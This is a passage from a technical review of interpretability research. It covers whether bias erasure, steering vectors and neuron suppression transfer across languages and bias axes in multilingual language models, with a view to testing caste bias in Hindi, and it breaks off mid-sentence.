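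The first direction INLP found in English and the first it found in French had a cosine similarity of 0.777, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity was 0.597 for the second pair and 0.453 for the third. Over all pairs among the first 100 directions, the average absolute similarity was 0.037. Random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the size of mBERT's hidden states, would average about 0.03.

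The shared directions are thus the ones that predict gender best. A probe can work in another language using only one of them. Removing gender information is harder, because any direction that remains in the target language can still be used to predict gender.

Even the best-matched English and French directions differ substantially. Erasing one direction removes a fraction of another equal to the square of their cosine, measured in squared length. The first pair has a cosine of 0.777, so erasing the English direction would remove about 60% of the French one and leave about 40%. For the third pair, about 80% would remain.

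### The gap in three dimensions

A small example shows how a probe can work in a language where erasure fails. Suppose a model represents caste with three perpendicular unit vectors, s, e and h. English and Hindi share s, only English uses e, and only Hindi uses h. English sentences about Brahmins are at s + e, and those about Dalits are at −(s + e). The corresponding Hindi sentences are at s + h and −(s + h). In (s, e, h) coordinates, the Brahmin sentences are at (1, 1, 0) in English and (1, 0, 1) in Hindi.

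An English-trained probe uses the vector (1, 1, 0). It gives Hindi sentences about Brahmins a score of

(1, 0, 1)·(1, 1, 0) = 1

and Hindi sentences about Dalits a score of −1. It classifies both correctly, relying entirely on s.

Erasing the English direction moves all the English sentences to (0, 0, 0), so their caste signal is gone. The Hindi sentences about Brahmins lose only the part that lies along the English direction:

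(1, 0, 1) − ½(1, 1, 0) = (½, −½, 1)

The squared length of the Hindi signal falls from 2 to 1.5, so 75% of it remains. Erasing both s and e would move these sentences to (0, 0, 1), which would still leave 50%.

Real sentences also vary for reasons unrelated to caste. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every dimension, the English probe classifies 92% of Hindi sentences correctly. A new probe trained on Hindi gets 99.8% with nothing erased, 99.3% with the English direction erased, and 97.7% with both s and e erased. Erasing both removes half the signal but hardly affects the new probe's accuracy, much as Spanish erasure hardly affected English gender prediction in mBERT.

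The example also shows how a researcher could mistake this failure for success. After the erasure, the old English probe gives the Hindi sentences a score of

(½, −½, 1)·(1, 1, 0) = 0

A probe trained before the erasure can no longer tell the castes apart in Hindi, although a new Hindi probe could do so almost perfectly. To find out whether an erasure has removed caste information from the model's representations of Hindi, a researcher therefore has to train a new probe on Hindi sentences after the erasure.

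### Differences between the gender experiment and a caste test

Gonen and colleagues measured whether hidden states reveal a person's gender. They did not measure whether mBERT prefers stereotypes about women, and they advise caution in applying their conclusions to other definitions of bias. The same experiment with caste would show whether a model distinguishes Dalits from Brahmins in both languages, but not whether it associates Dalits with crime in either language.

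The model is also small and old by current standards. The experiment covered only its final layer, but a probe may work best at one layer while an intervention affects the output most at another. The three languages are European and use the same alphabet, so Hindi might have less in common with English than French does.

Results for gender may not apply to caste because some of the language-specific gender directions may encode word endings. French and Spanish mark gender on many nouns and adjectives, as in *directeur* and *directrice*. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) cites evidence that having similar gender categories helps gender information transfer between languages more than belonging to the same language family does. Hindi and English have no such endings for caste, so the language-specific part of a caste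 representation might be smaller, or it might encode other things, such as local caste names like the Konkani *Bamon*.

### Later results in larger models

Peng, Hu and colleagues found that INLP also transferred poorly between languages in a newer model, Aya-expanse-8B. An erasure learned in English and applied directly to the model's hidden states barely changed stereotype scores in French, German and Dutch (*Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, 2025).

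Other work finds much more sharing between languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained probes for grammatical properties such as gender, number and tense across 23 languages. They identified the sparse features in Llama-3-8B that most affected each probe and zeroed those that mattered in at least two languages, which reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%. Zeroing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%.

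This result doesn't reverse the mBERT result, because the two experiments answer different questions. Brinkmann and colleagues chose which features to ablate by their effect on particular probes, then tested those same probes, showing that they rely on shared features. A new probe trained after the ablation might still find the property in features specific to one language, as in the three-dimensional example.

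Stronger evidence for transfer comes from model outputs. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied negation in six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a difference-of-means vector from 150 English sentence pairs, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and its negation. They then added or subtracted the vector at one layer while the models translated sentences. They counted an attempt as successful only if the translation gained or lost its negation, stayed in the right language and kept the rest of its meaning.

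Removing negation with the English vector succeeded in 77% to 99% of cases across English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and adding negation succeeded in 48% to 100%. Random vectors almost never worked. The steering effects also extended to four more languages, including Hindi.

Steering can succeed where erasure fails because it can push a hidden state past zero. In the three-dimensional example, the difference between the two English groups is (2, 2, 0). Subtracting it once from a Hindi state changes (1, 0, 1) to (−1, −2, 1). The shared coordinate changes sign, and the Hindi coordinate stays at 1. If later layers rely mainly on the shared coordinate, the output will change, even though a new probe could still read the original group from the Hindi coordinate. Nguyen and colleagues used strengths of two, four and six times the difference, so their intervention was stronger than erasure.

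Negation is also a favourable case because every language has it and it means much the same in each. But a caste stereotype depends on what people have written in a particular language, so a model may have learned it from Hindi text without learning it from English.

### Evidence from Hindi, Bengali and Telugu

The most direct test of erasure in Indian languages predates the mBERT experiment. In *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings*, Bansal, Garimella and colleagues (2021) used word vectors, which represent each word with the same list of numbers in every sentence. They used bilingual dictionaries to align the vectors for English, Hindi, Bengali and Telugu in one space, and computed a gender direction for each language from pairs such as "father" and "mother".

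They then erased one language's direction and measured how much this changed the gender component of neutral words, such as "journalist", in another language. Complete transfer would give a change of 100%. Erasing the English direction changed the component by an average of 14% in Hindi, 14% in Bengali and 4% in Telugu. The largest change for any pair was 35%, in English after erasing the Bengali direction.

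Erasing a gender subspace built from several languages reduced bias more than erasing one built from a single language. The bias score for a combined English and Hindi vocabulary was 0.013 before erasure. It rose to 0.015 when the English subspace was erased, but fell to 0.010 with the Hindi subspace and 0.007 with the pooled one. Pooled erasure helped much less when a classifier used the vectors to predict occupations from English biographies, reducing the accuracy gap between men and women only from 7.60 to 7.56 points.

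The low transfer between languages could be partly because the researchers aligned the languages after training. A modern language model learns its languages together and may align them better. Even so, Hindi remained difficult in a test with recent models. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tried to make models forget facts about invented authors. Their most successful method finds the directions in a model's weights that store the facts and projects them out. It resembles INLP but works on weights instead of hidden states.

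The table shows p-values for facts removed in English and tested in other languages. Lizzo and Heck count any value above 0.1 as successful forgetting.

| Model | Spanish | Italian | Hindi in Devanagari script | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Aya 23 | 0.248 | 0.263 | 0.040 | 0.149 |
| Llama 4 | 0.204 | 0.293 | 0.085 | 0.095 |

All three models passed in Spanish and Italian and failed in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Two passed when the same Hindi text was written in Latin letters, so the script seems to account for part of the difficulty. But a p-value does not measure how much a model has forgotten, and the Llama 4 results are close to the threshold. The intervention also did more damage in Hindi. In Llama 3, the score for general ability fell to 69% of its original level in Devanagari Hindi, compared with 86% in Spanish.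 A correction made in English could make a model worse at Hindi without achieving its purpose there.

Removing the facts jointly in every language except Devanagari Hindi raised the Hindi result above the threshold, to 0.201 in Aya 23 and 0.123 in Llama 4. The joint set seems to have included Hindi in Latin letters, which weakens the evidence of transfer.

Lizzo and Heck also separated the subspace that all the languages share from the parts specific to each. Removing the shared subspace made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing one language's part caused forgetting mainly in that language. This suggests that the model needs both parts to output a fact. A new probe needs only one of them, so this result is compatible with the one from mBERT.

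The right test for caste therefore depends on the purpose. If Hindi outputs depend on the part of the representation shared with English, a correction found in English could reduce caste bias in a Hindi chatbot while its hidden states still reveal caste. That may be enough for someone who only wants less biased answers, but anyone who wants to prevent later training from using the caste information again would need the stricter test with a new probe.

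Steering vectors can also fail to transfer to an Indian language. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026), vectors from other languages produced almost no gain in figurative language when Qwen3-8B wrote in Bengali, and a Bengali vector worked better. When the model wrote in German, vectors from other languages produced gains of 14 to 26 points, compared with 12 points from a German vector.

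Researchers should check that a method works within the target language before blaming a failure on transfer. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes to detect subject–verb agreement errors in 17 languages, using the model XGLM-1.7B. Guessing would give 50%, but the Hindi probe scored 37.5% on Hindi and the Urdu probe 43.3% on Urdu. The Basque probe scored 75.5% with slightly fewer examples, so a shortage of examples does not explain the low scores. Without a working Hindi probe, the accuracy of an English probe on Hindi is weak evidence of whether the two languages share a representation.

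Steering still had an effect in the same model. Across the 17 languages, a language's own direction increased the preference for grammatical sentences, measured in natural-log probability, by an average of 6.21 more than a random direction did. Directions from other languages increased it by an average of 2.85 more than a random direction, a little under half as much.

Caste experiments also need to confirm that a Hindi-trained probe can identify caste in Hindi sentences before any erasure. If it cannot, its failure after an erasure learned in English is no evidence that the erasure worked. The researcher needs to run an erasure learned in Hindi too, because its effect on Hindi sentences shows how much one learned in English could reasonably achieve.

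## Comparing bias neurons and sparse features across languages and axes

A direction combines the activity of thousands of units, so two languages can have similar directions without using the same units. Two recent studies compared the units themselves. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) ranked neurons by how much they contribute to stereotyped answers, in four languages and on seven bias axes. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) removed sparse features one at a time and measured how the bias changed. Neither study includes caste or an Indian language, and only the first includes religion.

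### Activation probability entropy

Gamboa and colleagues compared two ways of finding bias neurons. Activation probability entropy (APE) looks for neurons that are active on one kind of biased text and rarely on anything else. The researchers gave each model stereotypical sentences from CrowS-Pairs, sorted by axis, and neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For each neuron they recorded p(b), the share of text of type b on which its activation was above zero. They rescaled these shares to add up to one and computed their entropy:

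p′(b) = p(b) / [p(1) + p(2) + … + p(k)]

APE = −[p′(1) ln p′(1) + p′(2) ln p′(2) + … + p′(k) ln p′(k)]

A neuron active only on religious stereotypes has an APE of 0, and one equally active on all k types has the maximum, ln k. The researchers kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest APE, then narrowed these to the ones most active on biased text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this left an average of 747 neurons per axis.

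APE cannot identify a neuron that responds to every kind of prejudice, because it would discard that neuron as unspecific. Seven bias axes plus neutral Wikipedia text make eight types, so the maximum APE is ln 8, or 2.08. A neuron equally active on all seven kinds of stereotype and never on the neutral text would have an APE of ln 7, or 1.95, which is close to that maximum.

The method also does not measure how a neuron affects the answer. The models in this study use gated neurons, which multiply the recorded activation by a second number that can be negative, so a neuron could be active on sexist sentences and still push the model away from sexist answers.

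### Integrated gap gradients

The other method, integrated gap gradients (IG²), measures a neuron's effect on the answer. Gamboa and colleagues turned each CrowS-Pairs item into a sentence with a blank, such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", and compared the probabilities of the more biased answer ("Women") and the less biased one ("Men"). They then raised one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value a in m = 20 steps:

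IG² = (a/m)[g(a/m) + g(2a/m) + … + g(a)]

Here g(x) is the rate at which the gap P(Women) − P(Men) changes with the neuron's activation, measured at activation x. Multiplying each rate by the step size and adding the results gives roughly the total change in the gap as the neuron goes from off to its normal level. If the probabilities are 0.26 and 0.21 with the neuron off, and 0.30 and 0.20 with it on, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.10 and the neuron's IG² is about 0.05. The researchers added each neuron's scores over all the prompts and took the 500 neurons with the highest totals.

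A neuron can score highly on IG² without favouring either group. Suppose a neuron makes the model more confident that the blank needs a group name, raising the probability of "Women" from 0.20 to 0.30 and "Men" from 0.14 to 0.21. "Women" is still about 1.4 times as likely as "Men", but the gap between them has grown from 0.06 to 0.09. The neuron would therefore score highly on every axis where the model already leans towards the stereotype. If the score used the difference in log probabilities instead, it would be zero.

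### What suppression did to bias and to other abilities

To check the two methods, Gamboa and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had found and tested the models on versions of BBQ in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They measured bias with the BBQ score for ambiguous questions, averaged over the 150 stereotypes on which each unmodified model was most biased. They also gave the models multiple-choice knowledge tests in the same languages, before and after suppressing the IG² neurons.

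| Model | Bias score before | After APE suppression | After IG² suppression | Knowledge test before | Knowledge test after IG² suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Suppressing the IG² neurons cut the bias score by 85% in Llama, 22% in Gemma and 26% in Olmo. Suppressing the APE neurons cut it by 20%, 1% and 5% respectively, but raised Llama's score in German from 0.21 to 0.30.

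Llama lost the most ability, so part of its fall in bias to 0.07, which looks like the most impressive result, may come from worse reading of the questions. Guessing would score 25% on the four-option knowledge test, and Llama lost more than a third of its margin over that. Lost ability can lower the bias score because a model that picks at random among the three BBQ answers chooses each group equally often and scores 0, the same as a model that always correctly answers "unknown". Olmo's smaller improvement is better evidence that the neurons contribute to bias, because its knowledge score fell by only 1.5 points.

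The choice of stereotypes could also exaggerate the improvement. Items picked because a model's bias on them was extreme will tend to look less extreme after any disturbance to the model. Suppressing 500 random neurons would show how large this effect is, but Gamboa and colleagues report no such control. The APE results are a partial substitute, since switching off those neurons barely changed Gemma and Olmo. But those neurons may have little influence on any answer, so a better control would use neurons from the same layers with a similar effect on unrelated questions.

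The reductions varied widely between languages. In Olmo, the score fell by 56% in Filipino and 45% in Chinese, but only 10% in English and 5% in German. The German version of BBQ covers only gender, and the Filipino version covers only gender and sexual orientation. Only the English and Chinese versions include religion questions, and the scores are not broken down by axis, so the overall reduction could have occurred without any reduction in religious bias.

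The search for the 500 neurons used prompts in all four languages together. The experiment therefore shows that one set of neurons can affect all the languages used to find it. It did not test transfer between languages, for example whether suppressing neurons found with English prompts reduces bias in Chinese.

### Are the neurons for different languages "largely distinct"?

Gamboa and colleagues approached that question indirectly. They ran IG² separately on the prompts in each language, took the top 500 neurons each time, and counted how many two languages had in common:

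O = number of shared neurons / 500

The overlap in bias neurons between languages ranged from 6.6% for Chinese and Filipino in Olmo to 30.6% for English and Chinese in Llama. English and Chinese shared 20.6% in Gemma and 16.8% in Olmo, while Chinese and Filipino shared 12% in Llama. The researchers conclude that the neurons encoding bias in each language are "largely distinct".

Most of the neurons in each set differ, but the sets overlap far more than they would by chance. Llama has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), so two random sets of 500 would share about 0.1%, or less than one neuron. Chance overlap should be somewhat higher than this because most of Llama's bias neurons are in its last two layers. But even if both random sets were drawn only from those layers, they would share only about 9 neurons.

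| Comparison in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Shared neurons, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Two random sets from all 32 layers | 0.5 |
| Two random sets from two layers | 9 |
| Chinese and Filipino | 60 |
| English and Chinese | 153 |

The lowest overlap in the study, 33 neurons in Olmo, is still about three times the number that two random sets from two layers of that model would share. But some of the shared neurons may have nothing to do with prejudice. Every prompt asked for a one-word answer, and neurons that help produce such answers could rank highly in any language. Prompts about a harmless choice, such as tea or coffee, would show how much overlap the format alone produces.

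A fair comparison also needs an upper limit, which is the overlap between two different samples of English prompts, because even these would not give exactly the same 500 neurons. If the two English samples shared 60% of their neurons, a 30% overlap between English and Chinese would be half of the expected maximum. If they shared 95%, the same 30% would indicate a much larger difference between the languages.

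The low figures for Filipino may also reflect the choice of axes, since all 1,000 Filipino sentence pairs concern gender or sexual orientation. These two axes make up about 58% of the English pairs but 34% of the Chinese and 31% of the German ones. Comparing Filipino with Chinese neurons therefore partly compares gender and sexuality with a mixture of seven axes. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that languages with more training data share more bias neurons, but a test of this would have to use the same axes in every language to separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the axes.

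The position of the neurons also matters, because a model settles on particular words in its last layers, and a neuron there that makes "Women" more likely need not do the same for its Chinese translation. Tumurchuluun and colleagues found a related pattern in English-trained sparse features for Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each selected feature's direction with the vectors the model uses to choose its next token. At layer 11, 4.8% of these features aligned with some token more closely than chance would explain, compared with 74.7% at layer 31. A model could therefore use the same association for two languages in its middle layers but express it through different neurons in each. For caste, a neuron that promotes "Brahmin" in Latin letters might be absent from the Hindi set even if the model relies on the same stereotype for both languages in earlier layers.

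### More overlap between axes, and an unstable place for religion

Gamboa and colleagues repeated the comparison with the prompts sorted by axis instead of language. The overlap was higher, ranging from 11.4% to 80.8%. Each figure below is the average overlap between one axis and the other six.

| Axis | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4b-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25.5% | 42.4% | 47.6% |
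| Disability | 14.2% | 38.6% | 49.8% |
| Gender | 34.5% | 44.4% | 36.5% |
| Nationality | 38.2% | 39.7% | 60.1% |
| Religion | 22.4% | 48.6% | 50.5% |
| Socioeconomic status | 38.8% | 41.5% | 59.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 28.5% | 37.3% | 59.9% |

Religion has the second-lowest average in Llama and the highest in Olmo. A researcher who studied only Llama might conclude that religious prejudice mostly has its own neurons, but the Olmo average could suggest the opposite.

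The table also only weakly supports the researchers' main interpretation, that gender, nationality and social class are central to how models represent bias in general. Gender has the lowest average in Gemma, and nationality ranks fifth in Olmo. Even a stable ranking would not show that one axis depends on another, because overlap is symmetrical. If gender and religion share 200 neurons, the count is the same whichever axis depends on the other.

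The higher range of overlap between axes also doesn't show that prejudices are more alike than languages. The prompts for each axis came from several languages, so two axes usually had languages in common, which was not true of the comparisons between languages. The Filipino prompts also covered a different range of axes from those in the other languages. Neurons that raise confidence in group names, or help with one-word answers, would increase the overlap in both comparisons.

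Caste could overlap with social class, religion or neither. A researcher could find out by running IG² on Indian caste and religion pairs in English, which would keep the language and society the same. This would only count shared neurons, however. To test transfer, the researcher would have to suppress the neurons for one axis and measure bias on the other.

### Where a stereotype is readable and where it affects the answer

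Tumurchuluun and colleagues asked whether the layer where a probe best detects a stereotype is also the layer that most influences the answer. They used MBBQ, a set of matching BBQ questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, on six axes: age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

The probes were trained on questions whose text gives the correct answer, such as one describing a grandson struggling with a phone app. Each question was followed by either the correct answer, "grandson" in this example, or the stereotypical one, "grandfather". A probe at each layer used the hidden states, averaged over the whole text, to distinguish the two versions. The probes did best in the middle of the network. The average F1 score peaked at 0.85 in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, and at about 0.9 in layers 21 to 23 of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Probes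 trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 0.5.

In these examples the stereotypical answer is always wrong, so the probe may be detecting that an answer contradicts the text. A model could represent that contradiction without encoding any stereotype about old people and phones. Adding questions whose correct answer matches the stereotype would separate contradiction from stereotype.

To estimate influence on the output, the researchers used attribution patching. They ran two versions of a question, a "clean" one that should lead to the correct answer and a "corrupted" one that should invite the stereotype, and recorded the hidden states of both. For each layer they computed

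influence ≈ ∇M · (h_clean − h_corrupted)

M is the model's preference for the correct option over its strongest competitor in the corrupted run, and ∇M measures how M responds to a small change in the hidden state. The product estimates how much M would change if the clean hidden state replaced the corrupted one.

Estimated influence was highest at the last layer in all three models. The probes performed best at earlier layers, 53% of the model's depth before the last layer in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen. Choosing the layer with the best probe therefore does not guarantee the strongest effect on the answer.

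Despite the gap, an intervention in the middle layers could still change the answer through its effect on later layers. The late peak in influence is partly built into the measurement, because a model computes its answer directly from the last hidden state. Influence was already detectable at layer 11 in Llama, before the probe peak, and at layer 17 in the other two models.

### Sparse features that work in several languages

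Tumurchuluun and colleagues then looked for sparse features that respond differently to a stereotypical answer and its alternative. For example, they compared activity on "grandfather" and "grandson" after the same ambiguous text. For each axis, layer and part of the layer, they kept the three features with the largest difference.

In Llama, 139 of the features selected with one set of autoencoders had descriptions, and 123 of those descriptions matched the axis on which the researchers had found the feature. Many of the features concerned the groups themselves, such as those for pronouns, kinship terms, body weight or mental illness. The method probably explains this, because "grandfather" and "grandson" differ in age as well as in fit with the stereotype. A feature for old age would be selected even if it carried no prejudice, and there is little reason to expect that removing it would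 affect bias about sexual orientation.

The researchers next set one feature at a time to zero and measured the change in bias on a separate multilingual test, SHADES, in English, Spanish and Dutch. They scored the stability of each feature's effects with two ratios. The Language Specificity Score (LSS) uses the changes in bias in each language, and the Category Specificity Score (CSS) uses the changes on each axis:

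LSS or CSS = standard deviation of the changes / (mean absolute change + 0.00000001)

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. A score below 0.5 counts as stable.

| Autoencoders | Model | Features active at once | Features tested | Stable across languages | Stable across axes | Mean change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 50 of 32,768 | 535 | 98 (18%) | 0 | −0.055 |
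| Gemma-Scope | Gemma-2-9B | about 158 of 16,384 | 744 | 42 (6%) | 0 | −0.016 |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3-8B | about 26,893 of 32,768 | 702 | 44 (6%) | 0 | −0.0008 |
| Llama-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B | about 10,827 of 32,768 | 499 | 36 (7%) | 0 | +0.0002 |

The two multilingual sets are hardly sparse. In Qwen-Multi, about 82% of the features are active at once, which helps explain why removing one changes almost nothing. Only the first two sets, both trained on English text, provide much of a test.

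Removing a feature could also increase bias. For disability, removal on average raised bias by 0.280 with Llama-Scope and lowered it by 0.090 with Gemma-Scope. A feature that responds to a stereotype may help the model resist it, so researchers have to measure whether removing a feature raises or lowers bias before using it to reduce caste bias.

### Why small effects distort the specificity scores

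The specificity scores measure consistency without regard to size. These invented features show what can go wrong:

| Feature | English | Spanish | Dutch | LSS | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.300 | −0.200 | −0.400 | 0.27 | Stable |
| B | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.35 | Stable |
| C | −0.100 | −0.300 | −0.500 | 0.54 | Language-dependent |
| D | +0.001 | −0.002 | +0.001 | above 1 | Language-dependent |

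Feature B has almost no effect on bias but counts as stable. Feature C reduces bias substantially in all three languages but doesn't count as stable because the reductions differ in size. Feature D also has almost no effect, but tiny fluctuations around zero make it look language-specific. Tumurchuluun and colleagues acknowledge the problem with small effects and advise reading the scores together with the changes in bias.

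Chance can also produce a low score. If all three changes were independent random noise, between 7% and 11% of features would score below 0.5, depending on which formula the researchers used for the standard deviation. The 6% to 7% found in three of the four sets is no higher than chance would produce. Only the 18% in Llama-Scope is clearly higher, so the evidence for features that work across languages comes mainly from one set of autoencoders for one model.

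The same threshold is much stricter for axes, because more values have to be similar. With six axes, fewer than 1% of features would pass by chance. A feature could reduce bias on all six and still fail. For example, changes of −0.05, −0.10, −0.15, −0.20, −0.30 and −0.40 have a mean absolute value of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.12, which gives a CSS of about 0.6. The finding that no feature is stable across axes therefore rules out a feature with roughly equal effects on all six, but not one that reduces bias on all of them by different amounts.

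In Llama-Scope, the features that were stable across languages reduced measured bias by 46% to 79%, depending on the language, compared with 32% to 55% for the others. This advantage disappeared in both multilingual sets and reversed for English and Spanish in Gemma-Scope. Some of the advantage in Llama-Scope may come from the stability score, which divides by the mean absolute change, so features with larger average effects score lower and count as more stable.

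### How axes can share neurons without sharing an effect

Gamboa and colleagues found axes that share up to 80.8% of their top neurons, but Tumurchuluun and colleagues found no feature with a stable effect on all axes. These results are compatible, even setting aside the differences in models, units and tests. A neuron needs only a high enough score to rank in the top 500 for an axis, whereas a feature with a low CSS must have similar effects on every axis. For example, a neuron that adds 0.01 to the gap on religion and 0.10 to the gap on gender could make both top-500 lists but fail a test of equal effects.

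Listing the top neurons for an axis also hides any opposite effects a neuron has on different stereotypes within that axis. Suppose a neuron makes "Muslims" more likely relative to "Hindus" whenever it is active. In "The violent community is ___", it adds 0.06 to the stereotypical gap. In "The peaceful community is ___", where the stereotypical answer is "Hindus", it subtracts 0.04. Its average effect of +0.01 could be enough to place it among the top religion neurons, but suppressing it would weaken the first stereotype and strengthen the second.

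The way a neuron works makes such reversals easy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats each neuron as a steering vector whose sign and strength depend on the context. Part 1 describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels and when it asks for the name of a password-cracking program, John the Ripper. Two unrelated topics can thus share a neuron because they need the same word. This neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so a positive activation would push against that word.

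In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), he treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function. If this is right, a list of shared neurons should record the sign of each activation, since the same neuron could have one function when positive in a caste prompt and another when negative in a religion prompt.

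Suppressing a set of neurons may reduce bias on several axes even if no single neuron affects all of them. For example, 100 neurons might affect gender bias, another 100 religious bias, and the rest other axes. This would fit Gamboa and colleagues' results. They selected their 500 neurons using prompts on the axes they wanted to correct, so a set built without caste prompts would probably miss neurons specific to caste, however well it worked on gender and religion.

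### Neurons for knowledge about a culture

A correction for Indian prejudice might also depend on neurons that hold knowledge of Indian society. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used an entropy method like APE to find neurons that respond to one culture and separate them from neurons that respond to its language. They used texts in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not specific to the associated language. Switching off a culture's neurons made its texts harder for the model to predict and had little effect on other cultures' texts. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

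No neuron was specific to all six cultures, but the method made that almost certain because it keeps neurons with low entropy and excludes any that respond to all cultures about equally. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) used gradients instead and found neurons that support knowledge of many cultures. It subtracted each neuron's score on a version of the task without the questions, which helps to exclude neurons that only handle the answer format. Bias researchers could adapt this step for IG².

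Suppressing these general culture neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, cut Gemma-3-12b's accuracy on cultural questions from 64% to 38%, but its accuracy on a common-sense test fell by only 5 points. Suppressing random neurons left its accuracy on cultural questions at 64%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, suppressing the culture neurons cut accuracy on the common-sense test from 77% to 52%, so they were less specific to culture in that model.

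Yamamoto and colleagues also found neurons tied to individual countries. Suppressing the neurons for Mexico hurt performance most on questions about Mexico and second most on questions about Spain. Historically related societies may therefore share components, but the eight countries in this analysis did not include India.

Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons mainly in the upper layers, while Yamamoto and colleagues found theirs in the early and middle layers. Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier result in Gemma-3-12b, where the neurons found by the entropy method barely affected the answers. The researchers suggest that those neurons mostly respond to characteristic words. The best layer may also vary between cultures, since *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to identify less-represented cultures in later layers.

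Experiments on Indian cultures have so far produced only small and inconsistent effects. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about communities that speak Bengali, Hindi, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. Removing the Hindi neurons lowered accuracy on the Hindi questions by 2 points, but removing the Marathi neurons raised accuracy on the Marathi questions by 4 points. Removing the Urdu neurons raised accuracy on the Tamil questions by 3.7 points. The questions tested cultural knowledge, and a neuron that helps a model identify a Tamil custom may have no effect on whether it describes Tamils as dishonest.

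## Testing whether a vector for race or gender affects religion and caste

Lu and Rimsky found in *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) that a vector built from racial stereotypes can change what a language model writes about religion. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment measuring how a vector for race, gender or religion affects a model's prejudice against Dalits or any other caste group. The closest evidence comes from tests on other kinds of bias, mostly using American stereotypes, and the results conflict.

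### A race vector that changed answers about religion

Lu and Rimsky worked with Llama 2 7B Chat, an early chat model from Meta. They turned StereoSet items and some extra gender items into multiple-choice questions, each with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical answer, and computed one difference-of-means vector each for gender, race and religion. They then added a vector to the hidden states while the model completed sentences such as "The Muslim man worked as a".

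Without steering, the model refused to complete the sentences about race and religion. In a setup where it did answer, the race vector made it write that the Muslim man "worked as a terrorist on a plane". The religion vector had a milder effect, and the model made him a lawyer, doctor or engineer. It also produced ordinary jobs like these in the same setup with no bias vector. Lu and Rimsky suggest that the race vector worked best because it came from the largest set of examples.

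The evidence for gender is weaker. With the race vector, the model made the woman a teacher of underprivileged children and the man a software engineer at Google, but it had already given gender-stereotyped answers without steering. With the gender vector, it made both doctors. All these results are single completions of seven sentences, with no rates and no comparison with a random vector. They show that a race vector can affect an answer about religion, but not how often it does.

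Lu and Rimsky also found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the gender and race vectors in the chat model. Erasing one vector would therefore remove about 64% of the other's squared length. The similarity was lower in the base model (Llama 2 before safety training) and tended to fall in later layers. The other two pairs of vectors followed the same pattern.

### Shared prejudice or a shared signal for offensive text

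The high similarity has two plausible explanations. The model may use one shared representation for prejudice against women, Black people and Muslims. Or safety training may have added a signal meaning roughly "this is offensive", which every bias vector contains because stereotypes about any group are offensive. Lu and Rimsky lean towards the second explanation. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, leads the model to treat different prejudices as one broad class of topics to refuse.

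Two of their observations support this view. The vectors were less alike before safety training, and adding any one of them on its own made the chat model call the prompt offensive and refuse to answer. But the base model's vectors may also have been noisier, since a base model is trained less on multiple-choice questions, and noise lowers cosine similarity. If random noise made up half the squared length of each vector, a true similarity of 0.8 would measure only 0.4. As with overlapping neurons, a researcher can estimate the highest similarity the noise allows by comparing two race vectors, each computed from half of the race items.

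If the model has a shared representation of prejudice, subtracting the race vector should weaken the model's association between Dalits and crime, in the base model too. If the vector mostly signals that text is offensive, subtracting it would mainly change how often the model declines to answer. A BBQ-style caste test can distinguish these effects by counting "unknown" answers separately from biased ones.

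The vectors themselves also allow a test. A researcher could compute an offence direction from insults that have nothing to do with social groups, such as remarks about someone's cooking, and remove it from both bias vectors. If g, r and o are the gender, race and offence directions, the similarity that remains is

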